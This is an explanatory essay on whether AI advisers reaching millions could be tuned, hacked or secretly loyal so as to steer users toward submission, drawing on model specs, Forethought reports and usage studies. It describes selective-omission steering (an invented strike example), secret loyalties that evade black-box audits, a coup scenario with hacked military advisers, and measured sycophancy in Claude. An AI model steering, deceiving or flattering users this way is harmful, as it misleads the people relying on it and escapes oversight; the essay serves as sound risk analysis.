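# AI advice to millions of people and the risk that it is used to steer them

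## What an advice-giving AI is and what the claim about it says

An AI assistant is a conversational system that a company builds on a large language model and offers to the public. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best-known. People ask these systems to fix code and draft letters, but also whether to see a doctor about a lump, leave a husband or take a job in another city. Answers to questions like these are personal guidance, meaning advice on what the user should do in their own life, rather than general information. Hundreds of millions of people can now get such advice from an AI assistant.

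One claim about these advisers is that someone could fabricate, manipulate or tune them to nudge a whole population toward submission. Researchers have taken at least the first half of this claim seriously. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of a long paper by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and others, lists the risk that assistants may manipulate users for the benefit of developers or third parties. Listing the risk is not evidence that such manipulation has happened or would work. Judging either requires knowing where an assistant's advice comes from.

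### The layers behind an answer

The developer trains the model, and the operator offers an assistant to the public. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT, but a bank or an employer can rent a model and build its own assistant on it. Together, the developer and the operator control most of the five layers that shape what a user reads.

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a likelihood to each possible next word, and it produces a reply by predicting one word after another. Developers first set those likelihoods in pre-training, by training the model on enormous quantities of text, most of it from the web. Anyone who publishes online therefore has a slight influence on the model, while the developer decides which text to include.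 Users can see almost none of this. Developers seldom disclose the full contents of their training data, though the European Union's AI Act requires them to publish some information about it.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not yet give advice. Fine-tuning, further training that shapes how the model behaves, turns it into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade sample answers, and training then makes the kinds of answer they grade highly more likely. OpenAI intended its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its written rules for its models, to guide the researchers and labellers who create the data for this method. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on a longer statement of principles. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role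 in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour.

The developer controls fine-tuning, and a change there reaches every user of the model at once. Outsiders can read the developer's published principles but cannot observe how they are applied. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticizes Anthropic for explaining little about how the constitution enters training and for describing its more specific guidelines only briefly and abstractly. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) goes further, arguing that the language of constitutions risks obscuring who holds the power to shape the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company's rules do not cover every internal policy distinction and that its models do not yet fully follow them. Published principles are therefore good evidence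 of what a company says it wants but much weaker evidence of how its assistant behaves.

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the user usually cannot see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out the company's rules for its models, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then instructions from customers who build on its models, and then the user's requests. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instructions that outrank their own. It also sees reasons to vary the system-level rules by product and by user characteristics such as age, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers because the model was given different instructions.

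OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other first-party products. Askell and colleagues let an operator keep its system prompt confidential, but want Claude to admit that one exists if a user asks. Users cannot check from the chat window whether either company keeps its promise.

Many assistants also search the web, add the pages they retrieve to the user's question, and base their answers on them. The publisher of any retrieved page therefore supplies some of the text the model reads. OpenAI gives such text no authority to issue instructions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. But the model still uses the text as evidence, so a slanted page can slant an answer without containing any instructions. Users can check this layer more easily than the others when the assistant cites its sources, because they can open them. However,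 Sadeddine and colleagues warn that some citations are invented, and that some real sources do not contain what the model attributes to them.

The last layer is stored memory, the notes about a user that a product keeps from one conversation and supplies to the next. The notes come from the user's own remarks, but the operator decides what the product keeps and when it supplies the notes to the model. Some products let the user read and delete them. OpenAI leaves memory out of its published rules, on the ground that the rules describe the model and not the whole product, so the most personal layer is also the one with the least public documentation.

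### A worker asks about a strike

In an invented example, a warehouse worker in the United States asks an AI assistant whether she should join a lawful strike over pay that her union has called for Monday. An even-handed assistant tells her that she will lose wages while she is out, though the union may pay her something from a strike fund. It also tells her that her employer can legally hire permanent replacements but cannot legally fire her for striking. It adds that the strike's chances of success depend partly on how many workers join, and suggests that she discuss her circumstances with the union or a labour lawyer before deciding.

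Now suppose she reads this instead: "Your employer will not pay you for the days you are out. Some strikes end with no raise. In a strike over pay, the law allows your employer to hire permanent replacements. Many people settle disagreements about pay by talking to their manager. Your rent will still be due next month. The law also allows you to go to work on Monday."

Every sentence in the answer is true, so a line-by-line fact-check would find no errors. But the answer leaves out the strike fund, the rule against dismissal, the claim that replaced strikers generally have to be recalled when jobs open, and everything she might gain. She could easily come away believing that she would permanently lose her job if she went on strike.

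### Steering and what resembles it

Steering means deliberately shaping an assistant's advice so that many users think or act in a way that serves someone else, without telling them. This can be done without lying. OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and says that steering can include concealing relevant facts and emphasizing them selectively. Askell and colleagues likewise say that technically true statements and misleading implications can be used to deceive. As a rough test, they suggest that something is probably wrong if the person or AI influencing someone would be uncomfortable disclosing it, or expects that person to be upset on finding out.

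The academic terms fit the strike answer less neatly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Each sentence of the tilted answer supplies relevant facts and looks like rational persuasion, but the whole answer belongs with manipulation because its selection of facts misrepresents the worker's position. It also exploits a bias that El-Sayed and colleagues mention, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, because the worker reads only a list of losses. They admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since one speaker often uses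 both at once. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good science and also shames the client about his body.

Steering differs from open persuasion in that it is not disclosed. If the same six sentences appeared under the heading "Why the company hopes you will not strike", the worker would know whose case she was reading and could discount it. Existing rules allow less disclosure than that. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer who has built an app on the model instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks for its view, the model answers with a flat no and gives reasons. OpenAI marks this reply as correct, but notes that the user may not know of the instruction and that some intentional deception would breach its usage policies. An employer could presumably write a similar instruction about strikes. Anthropic lets operators switch off balanced treatment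 of controversial topics for purposes such as debate practice, but forbids them to have Claude deceive users in ways that could harm those users.

A tilt is a consistent lean in an assistant's advice toward one side, whether or not anyone intended it. Askell and colleagues describe how one might arise. A developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does the person no good, and the model generalises that narrow rule into a broad disposition to protect itself from blame. An assistant with that disposition might well advise the worker against striking, simply because caution rarely gets an adviser into trouble. Her employer would benefit without having done anything to influence the advice. A steered answer could be worded identically, so tests of the answers alone can establish a tilt, but establishing steering requires evidence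 of purpose.

A plain error, such as giving the worker the wrong date for the strike, misleads without favouring anybody. Over many questions, such errors don't consistently favour one side, so mistakes and omissions that do are a sign of a tilt.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise from the human grading described above, if graders give higher marks to answers that agree with them. A sycophantic assistant would encourage the worker who writes that she is eager to walk out, and would give her frightened colleague reasons to stay at work. Sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, whereas steering pushes everyone toward the same choice. The two are easy to confuse in a careless test. If every tester sounds nervous about the strike, a sycophantic assistant will seem to favor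 the employer.

### Who acts, and what trace remains

The claim comes in three versions, according to how the slanted answer reached the worker.

| Version | What happens | Who acts | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The text is not what it purports to be: a person wrote it, another model produced it, or someone edited it afterwards | Whoever controls the path between the model and the screen | A mismatch between what the user saw and the record of what the model generated |
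| Manipulated | Someone acting outside the operator's declared process alters the output | An intruder, a rogue employee, or an outsider who plants text on the web | Access and change logs inside the company; the planted page, while it stays online |
| Tuned | The operator deliberately shapes the output through training or standing instructions | The operator, or a developer working with it | Training data, guidance to graders, system prompts and internal approvals; also a pattern across many users' answers |

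Fabricating an assistant's messages is easier than it may seem. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can insert messages into a conversation under the assistant's name that the assistant never generated. Milder disguises are routine. OpenAI allows an assistant called Fred to say it doesn't know which model it runs on, because the operator wants this kept confidential. Askell and colleagues allow a similar persona but don't allow it to directly deny that it is Claude.

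In the table, "manipulated" means that someone has tampered with the output, whether or not the output manipulates anyone in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense. For example, an intruder could tamper with an assistant just to make it swear.

Whether output is manipulated or tuned depends on the company's own procedures. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to dwell on the costs of strikes. The output is manipulated if she does this on her own initiative and tuned if her managers approved it. The worker reads the same six sentences either way, so telling the cases apart requires the company's records. Anyone reading the conversations is also unlikely to notice the pattern because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, the vast quantity of conversations goes without human review.

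### Why submission is the harder thing to show

Submission is a settled habit of deferring to the adviser, or to an authority the adviser favours, instead of using one's own judgement. If the tilted answer persuades the worker to go in on Monday, she has changed her mind about one strike, and a conversation with a colleague may change it back. She has submitted only if she has stopped weighing such questions herself, so that next time she asks what to do and does it.

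Heavy reliance does not amount to submission either. People depend on doctors and encyclopedias whose statements they cannot verify, and Askell and colleagues count this as healthy as long as the trust responds to whether the source deserves it. Reliance becomes submission when the trust stops responding in this way. To demonstrate submission, a study would have to follow the same people over time and across subjects, and find that they keep deferring after the adviser has given them good reason to stop. An experiment that records a change of opinion after one conversation shows a real but much smaller effect.

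The claim's political importance depends on this stronger notion. Askell and colleagues observe that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers to follow orders and citizens to comply, so refusal by enough of them acts as a check. They fear that AI will do these people's work and make their consent unnecessary. The claim about advisers describes a different way to lose that check, in which people's cooperation is still needed but they no longer refuse to give it.

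### Five questions

Some of the evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign participants to treatments by chance, so they can attribute any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, to the treatment. The control group does not receive the treatment under study; in a trial of the strike answers, it might read the even-handed one. Other evidence comes from audits. A black-box audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might send the worker's question a thousand times and count what the answers omit. A white-box audit also examines the model's internals, its training data or the operating records.

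The claim divides into five questions, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

1. Do many people ask? An adviser whom few consult about their lives cannot move a population, however skilfully somebody has slanted it.
2. Do they follow the advice? People may ask an assistant about a strike as they ask a brother-in-law, and then do as they intended.
3. Can a tilt move them? Advice may carry weight when it is balanced and lose it when it leans, if users notice the lean.
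4. Has it happened? This is a question about particular companies and systems. It covers crude edits to a system prompt as well as secret loyalties, undisclosed dispositions that someone trains into a model to serve a particular actor.
5. Could anyone detect it? If the available tests would miss a competent attempt, then the absence of known cases says little about the fourth question.

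## The argument that one adviser could steer a population

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) argued, about a year before ChatGPT's release, that AI assistants might one day shape their users' opinions. This argument and later versions of it rest on six premises, though no author lists them in quite this form: an assistant reaches very many people, they trust it, it advises them in private, it knows a good deal about each of them, one organisation controls every copy, and the advice leans the same way for everyone. Propaganda, broadcasting and search engines each meet some of these conditions, but an assistant could meet all six, which is the main reason to treat it as more than another medium.

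### The six premises

Reach alone is not new, since a national broadcaster speaks to millions of people at once and a popular search engine answers questions from most of a country's population. Propagandists often need many workers to reach people. Barnes guesses that they spend tens of billions of dollars worldwide, though she found no reliable figure, and she cites an estimate that paid party workers write about 500 million Chinese social media posts, or 0.5% of the total. The operator of a popular assistant already has an audience, because people come to the assistant for help with tasks such as filling in a tax form and may then ask about other things.

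Trust is harder to gain. Viewers of a state television channel usually know who owns it and can discount what they hear. A search engine needs less trust, because it lists pages and leaves the user to choose among them. An assistant merges the pages into one answer, and Sadeddine and colleagues warn that this discourages people from comparing sources and forming their own view. If the answer cites no sources, the user faces what they call a "source barrier" and has to trust the answer without checking it. Barnes describes how users might come to rely on an assistant for questions they cannot check, because it answers correctly on everyday matters where they know the truth and sounds wise about everything else. Someone who wanted to steer users would therefore have reason to keep the checkable answers accurate.

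Journalists, rival politicians and viewers all hear the same broadcast and can answer it. Search results vary somewhat from person to person, but a researcher can type in the same query and see roughly what other people see. Ordinarily, only the user and the operator see a conversation with an AI assistant, so bad advice tends to go unanswered. An outsider can ask the assistant the same question but cannot easily reproduce the months of earlier conversation that may have shaped the reply.

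Broadcasters and pamphleteers write for an average listener or reader. Advertisers on search engines target people more narrowly, but with messages prepared in advance. Sadeddine and colleagues foresee advisers on phones and computers that draw on a person's emails, calls, calendar and location, remember past conversations and adapt to the user's mood. They think that malicious or commercial actors could use this access to influence what people buy, what they think about a political question, or whether they vote. If a warehouse worker has told her assistant that her rent is overdue, it knows that lost pay will weigh most with her when she decides whether to strike. The same knowledge would help an honest adviser, so this premise implies that the assistant would have more influence over her, but not that the influence would be used against her.

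AI assistants differ most from older propaganda in how centrally they can be controlled. A propaganda ministry has to work through thousands of writers and officials, some of whom will garble the message or quietly refuse to pass it on. An assistant's operator can change the wording of the advice itself in every conversation at once. The nearest precedent is search, where one company can change the ranking for every user, but a ranking mostly orders pages that other people wrote.

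The remaining premise, a common lean, would turn influence over individuals into influence over a population. Ten million human advisers have different prejudices and make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same lean across ten million conversations. A television bulletin or a search ranking can also push many people in one direction, but an assistant can vary its wording for each person as it does so. To steer two workers toward the same choice, it might frighten one about her rent and assure the other that her manager is reasonable.

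Sycophancy weakens this premise, because a sycophantic adviser agrees with whatever each person already thinks. Barnes expects training on user feedback to encourage sycophancy, so anyone who wanted the advice to lean the same way for everyone would have to overcome it.

### The written versions

Barnes starts from a sceptical reading of the evidence on older media. Political canvassing in the United States appears to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She found that propaganda and misinformation also had small measurable effects, about one or two percentage points of vote share, although most of the studies looked at small doses, such as a few minutes of television a week. She attributes these small effects to the fact that campaigns cannot spend hours every week with each voter, as a friend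 or partner can. Because an AI system can spend that much time with each person, she suggests that the right comparison may be with an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

Barnes turns this into a benchmark called the "assistant bot". A person gets an assistant tailored to them and uses it as much as they like. The system meets the benchmark if there is an even chance that the person comes to expect better advice from it than from their friends on matters they cannot check, lets it strongly filter the information they receive, and becomes locked in to the product. In 2021 Barnes gave a 30% chance that developers could build this, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning. She calls such figures "very made-up numbers", and they are best read as a record of how seriously she took the idea. She also judged the whole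 threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

She also argues that a persuader does not need to convert anyone permanently, as long as people return for more advice before the effect of the last conversation wears off. She thinks the most likely steering is mild. In her central scenario, states mostly keep chatbots from expressing opinions on controversial subjects and have them push gently on lesser ones, while filtering what people see. A reader commenting on the essay thought even this gave chatbots too large a role, since AI would be dangerous enough if it only made censorship far cheaper and ordinary propaganda twice as effective. If the reader is right, a well-behaved assistant would remove only part of the danger.

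*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, adds to the argument a group with a motive to steer others. Most of the report concerns AI systems that replace soldiers and officials, and it states that the risks it describes depend on AI much more capable than what existed when it was published in April 2025. In one scenario, however, a military has come to rely on AI for strategic advice, and most personnel use the same adviser because it is better than the others. A group of officers hacks the system and has it tell everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support in the armed forces and has already succeeded. Hardly anybody resists, because nobody wants to be the last to do so.

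Davidson explains the logic in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to succeed. This is why plotters capture radio stations, and why a minority can win. Davidson thinks that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, the 10% could be enough.

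Private advice is in one respect a worse tool for this than a captured radio station. Everyone who hears a broadcast knows that the others have heard it too, but an officer alone with his adviser must guess what it has told his colleagues. The scenario also requires only that a few thousand people believe one lie for perhaps a day. It shows how a single compromised adviser could do great damage, but it lends little support to the idea that advice could make a whole society obedient.

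Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, are concerned with models whose loyalty is built in rather than introduced by a later hack. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which rules out accidental bias toward an actor.

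Secrecy matters because it disables the usual remedies. If a company published rules telling its assistant to favour the company, journalists could criticise the rules, customers could leave and legislators could act. Kwon and colleagues accept that such pressures may deal with open loyalties, but they call for technical methods to detect hidden loyalties, which are designed to escape them.

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. One is how widely the loyalty is active: it may respond only to a narrow trigger that the attacker has defined, or the model may watch every conversation for an opening. The other is how free its actions are, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges will help. With the warehouse worker's employer as an invented principal, the combinations look like this:

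| | One fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Asked about one particular strike, it always leaves out the strike fund | Asked about that strike, it picks the argument for staying at work that best suits the user |
| **Active in any context** | Whenever it judges that the employer's interests are at stake, it recommends the same anti-union website | In any such conversation, it gives whatever advice helps the employer most |

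*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay that builds on the paper, gives a hypothetical example of a fairly narrow loyalty. A model behaves normally on 99% of questions but nudges users toward North Korea's views when they discuss the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. Testers would have few chances to catch such a loyalty, but it would also affect few decisions, and hardly any personal ones. A loyalty broad enough to affect most of what people ask about would leave traces in far more conversations.

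*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could disempower people without anyone plotting it. Economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, in this account, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also follow incentives that are already bad for people more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when companies enriched by AI spend money to shape policy and public opinion. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way.

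In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI acting as adviser, therapist, colleague and partner, because people have limited access to patience and understanding from one another and AI can supply both cheaply. Societies took a long time to learn to recognise spam and crude propaganda bots, and they may be too slow to develop the new "cultural antibodies" they will need against subtler forms of influence. In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but loses its influence on the world. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have more means than ever to create and share their art but remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems can reliably override human judgement.

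In the account given by Kulveit and colleagues, people could end up in something close to submission without anyone steering them, and no one would be guilty of causing it. This account requires more assumptions than one in which someone manipulates people deliberately. AI has to displace people from most of the economy and culture, and the institutions that might object have to fail together. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect competition to push in this direction, but these are arguments about incentives, not measurements of a process already under way.

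### How many people would change course

A simple multiplication shows what any of these scenarios would have to achieve:

people moved = N × s × d × c

N is the number of people who ask for advice on some matter, and s is the share of them who use the altered system. The factor d is the share of those cases in which the tilt changes the recommendation. It is usually well below 1, because an honest assistant would often have given the same advice. The factor c is the chance that a changed recommendation changes what the person does.

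Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million people ask for advice, 60% of them use the altered system, the tilt changes the recommendation in 5% of those cases, and one in ten changed recommendations affects what the person does.

10,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 30,000

Six million people use the altered system, and 300,000 of them receive a recommendation they would not otherwise have received. The recommendation changes what 30,000 of these people do, while the other 270,000 do what they were going to do anyway.

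The formula only multiplies its factors, so an error in any of them changes the result in proportion. With c at 0.01 the result is 3,000, and with c at 0.5 it is 150,000. Usage records can narrow down N and s. Estimating d requires a comparison with an unaltered system, and estimating c requires trials with a control group. The factors also affect one another. An operator can raise d by tilting the advice more, but more users will then notice, and some of them will ignore the advice or switch to a competitor, so a modest tilt is probably the most effective.

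The effect of 30,000 changed decisions on a society depends on whether something combines them. If they are scattered, one worker might stay off a picket line, a man with chest pain might wait another week before seeing a doctor, and a couple in another country might decide against moving house. Some of these people may suffer badly, and a company could profit if all 30,000 bought its product, but such scattered decisions do not combine into power over a society.

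An election adds up individual changes of vote. If 30,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates moves by 60,000, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A candidate who would have won by 50,000 votes now loses by 10,000. If the same people stay at home instead, the gap moves by 30,000 and the candidate still wins. The effect also depends on where the voters live. If the 30,000 are spread evenly over 300 constituencies, 100 people switch in each, which would change the result only in the very closest constituencies.

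This is not a large effect by the standard of older media. If all 10 million people voted and 30,000 of them switched, the favoured candidate's share would rise by 0.3 percentage points, less than the one or two points in the studies that Barnes reviewed. The campaign in this example would matter because the election was close, and bad weather might also change the result of a close election.

Neither the scattered choices nor the votes amount to submission. More than 99% of the people who asked did what they would have done anyway, and the rest changed one decision each. The formula has no term for time, so it cannot represent a habit. In the formula, submission would be a c that stays high however bad the advice becomes. Barnes's remark about people returning before the effect wears off suggests how repeated nudges might add up to lasting influence, but it is a conjecture, and she offers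 no evidence that a population has ever been influenced this way.

### Objections and replies

A company's competitors reduce s, and they give users who suspect its assistant is slanted another one to ask. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that if one company's model is secretly loyal to some person, a rival's probably is not, because a single principal is unlikely to penetrate every leading company. A government could therefore give the same problem to models from several companies and investigate where they disagree. In the AXRP interview, Davidson makes a similar point about weapons makers, which would have to collude to stage a coup. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, offer further protection because the developer cannot alter a copy already on someone else's computer.

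This is probably the strongest objection to the idea that one adviser could steer everybody, but it depends on the market staying competitive. The essay's author thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others. Forethought gives reasons to expect fewer leading developers, including the rising cost of training, the possibility that governments will centralise the work, and the speed a company might gain by using AI to do its AI research. Competition also helps only users who consult more than one adviser. Downloading an open model stops its developer from changing that copy, but doesn't show that the model was sound to begin with. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train such models to have secret loyalties that black-box audits miss.

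Competition between AI assistants protects users less against unintended bias than against deliberate steering. Companies that train on similar web text and reward similar answers may produce assistants with the same biases, and a user who consults three of them will then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

A second reason for doubt is that employees talk. Forethought concedes that, with the AI of its day, building a secret loyalty into a prominent system would take so much technical work that doing it unnoticed would be very difficult. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that a culprit who is exposed can be dismissed, prosecuted or shut out of the industry. It also counts only about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly heads of AI companies and senior officials of a few states, so auditors can test for loyalty to each of them by name.

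Forethought's reply considers a time when AI systems do most of the work of building new ones. An executive could then give the order to machines, and there might be no engineer left to object. But as the essay points out, a person would still have to type the instruction, and a company that logs instructions and reviews the logs would have a record of it. Changing the system prompt takes far fewer people than changing the training, but it leaves a short text that any employee with access can send to a journalist. Leaks offer the least protection against the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it involves no secret.

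People also listen to their families, colleagues, newspapers and the radio, and an assistant competes with all of them. Sadeddine and colleagues conclude that language models mostly amplify problems the web already had, including mass manipulation of opinion. Barnes is more sceptical than many people who share her worry. She thinks that most past alarms about the decline of public reasoning were mistaken, and that new ones should meet a higher standard of proof.

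The best answer is that an assistant can come between people and their other sources. Someone who reads her assistant's news summaries still gets the newspapers' reporting, but the assistant selects and words what she sees. Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out to become harder as more of social and cultural life passes through AI systems. The strength of this answer depends on how much of their reading people have handed over to assistants. A worker who consults an assistant twice a month and talks to her colleagues every day has plenty of independent information about a strike, but she may have much less about an illness she has mentioned only to the assistant.

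Barnes also gives the main argument that users would resist being steered. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by avoiding manipulation themselves, so natural selection is unlikely to have left people with weaknesses that a stranger could easily exploit. She distinguishes the beliefs that guide people's actions from those they profess to show which group they belong to, and suspects that professed beliefs are easier to change and matter less. A trial might therefore record a large shift in stated opinion while c stayed close to zero.

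Her evolutionary argument, however, covers short encounters with people we have no reason to trust, whereas an assistant that has given good advice for a year has given its users a reason to trust it. People usually stop trusting an adviser after catching it in a mistake, so a careful operator would tilt only the advice that users cannot check. Clumsy steering is easier to resist. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, a state creates an AI celebrity to praise the ruling party and gets only ridicule. Such resistance probably protects people well against slogans but less well against advice that omits a strike fund.

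The last objection is that the same arithmetic applies to good advice. If an honest assistant corrected a mistaken plan in the same share of cases, that would mean 30,000 better decisions under the invented numbers. Barnes hopes that assistants certified as truthful will widen access to knowledge and filter out manipulative material. She thinks the order of events matters, because people who adopt such assistants early would have some protection, whereas those who already control persuasive systems could take over any later attempt to guarantee the truth. Frightening people away from assistants would also do harm. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using ChatGPT reasoned less well about difficult cases than ChatGPT did alone, possibly because they were reluctant to trust it.

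These benefits are a reason to protect honest assistants, but they do not reduce the risk. Good advice earns trust that a later operator or intruder could exploit, so the most useful assistant is also the one most worth capturing. Somebody must also decide what counts as truthful. In both her central and pessimistic scenarios, Barnes imagines Western governments requiring assistants to pass on official guidance about elections and about which sources to believe. Such a rule might well improve the advice most people receive, but it would also give every later government a lawful way to alter that advice.

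## How many people ask AI for guidance and how far they defer

The arithmetic above used a made-up figure of 10 million people asking for advice. Nobody has counted the real number directly, but companies publish how many people use their assistants, and several studies estimate what those people ask.

### How many people use an assistant

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and passed 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to a timeline of OpenAI's announcements in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

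OpenAI's rivals also have very large audiences. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and that Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. It cautions against comparing these with OpenAI's weekly figure, because a monthly count includes people who use an assistant only once, and a weekly count misses many of them. The totals can't be added either, because many people presumably use more than one assistant. Still, they suggest that no company has the whole market, and that a bias in any one of the three largest assistants could reach roughly a billion people.

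Anthropic is much smaller. Mediasat reports that it disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026. Its size matters because the most detailed studies of personal guidance come from Anthropic and cover only Claude users.

All these figures come from the companies, and they don't distinguish someone who wants one recipe from someone who consults an assistant all day. They may also become a poorer guide to how much advice people receive, because a study of what people ask for would miss advice that nobody requested. OpenAI, for example, now sells agents called dots, which run continuously, monitor a user's email and calendar, and flag things without being asked.

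### How many of them want personal guidance

The broadest study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), uses OpenAI's own data. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025. They used an automated system to sort what they describe as a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of the conversations, while programming and self-expression each had a small share. A United Nations University summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts practical guidance at around 29% of use. It also reports that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

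The 29% for practical guidance includes workout plans, hobby ideas and tutoring, which alone accounts for roughly 10% of all messages, according to United Nations University. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of people asking how to run their lives. Other common categories are just as broad. The classifier instructions in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) define "asking" as seeking information or advice for better decisions at work, at school or in personal life, so a question about a tax deadline counts as well as one about a divorce.

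A second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), independent of the AI companies, covers 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated to researchers. Most use was personal in all four countries. Over three years, conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew to at least a fifth of use. Standard categories hid local needs such as health, religion and self-reflection. The most private users seem the most likely to refuse to donate their chat histories, so the true share of personal conversations could well be higher.

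Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much narrower definition. It counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, as in "Should I…?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. Researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

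Politics is not one of the nine domains, which together covered 98% of the guidance conversations. Either very few people asked Claude how to vote or whether to join a protest, or the classifier put such questions in another domain, such as ethics. The definition of guidance excluded requests for a general opinion on a party or a policy. Anyone hoping to steer Claude's users politically through personal guidance would therefore have few direct opportunities. Questions about jobs, illness and money are far more common, and biased answers to them would more obviously serve an employer, an insurer or a bank than a political party.

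If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users each had one conversation a week, and 6 per cent of those conversations sought personal guidance, as on Claude, 72 million people would ask for it every week. The real number is probably higher, since many people have more than one conversation a week and Claude is used unusually often for programming. But this estimate applies a rate from one company's users to another's, so it should be treated as an order of magnitude.

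Surveys reach people whom transcripts cannot, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Large Language Models in the UK*, an Oxford Internet Institute survey by Enock and Margetts, found that 31% of regular users of language models had turned to them for personal and emotional support, including talking through problems and getting help with decisions. Women were more likely than men to do so, and younger people used the models more for every activity in the survey. Of all respondents, 38% trusted the models for advice on personal relationships and 67% for information about health. The institute's summary gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The wording matters because a person can trust an assistant to explain a blood test and still ignore its recommendation to see a doctor.

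The British 31% is consistent with Anthropic's 6% because the first is the share of people who have ever asked AI for guidance, while the second is the share of conversations in which people ask for it. If one conversation in seventeen is a request for guidance, a large minority of regular users will soon have made one.

### How often Claude tells people what they want to hear

Anthropic also measured sycophancy in the guidance conversations, using a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The classifier rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In typical failures, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story, or helped someone read romantic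 interest into ordinary friendliness.

Pressure from users explains part of this. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. In these cases Claude deferred to the user, the opposite of what the claim about submission predicts.

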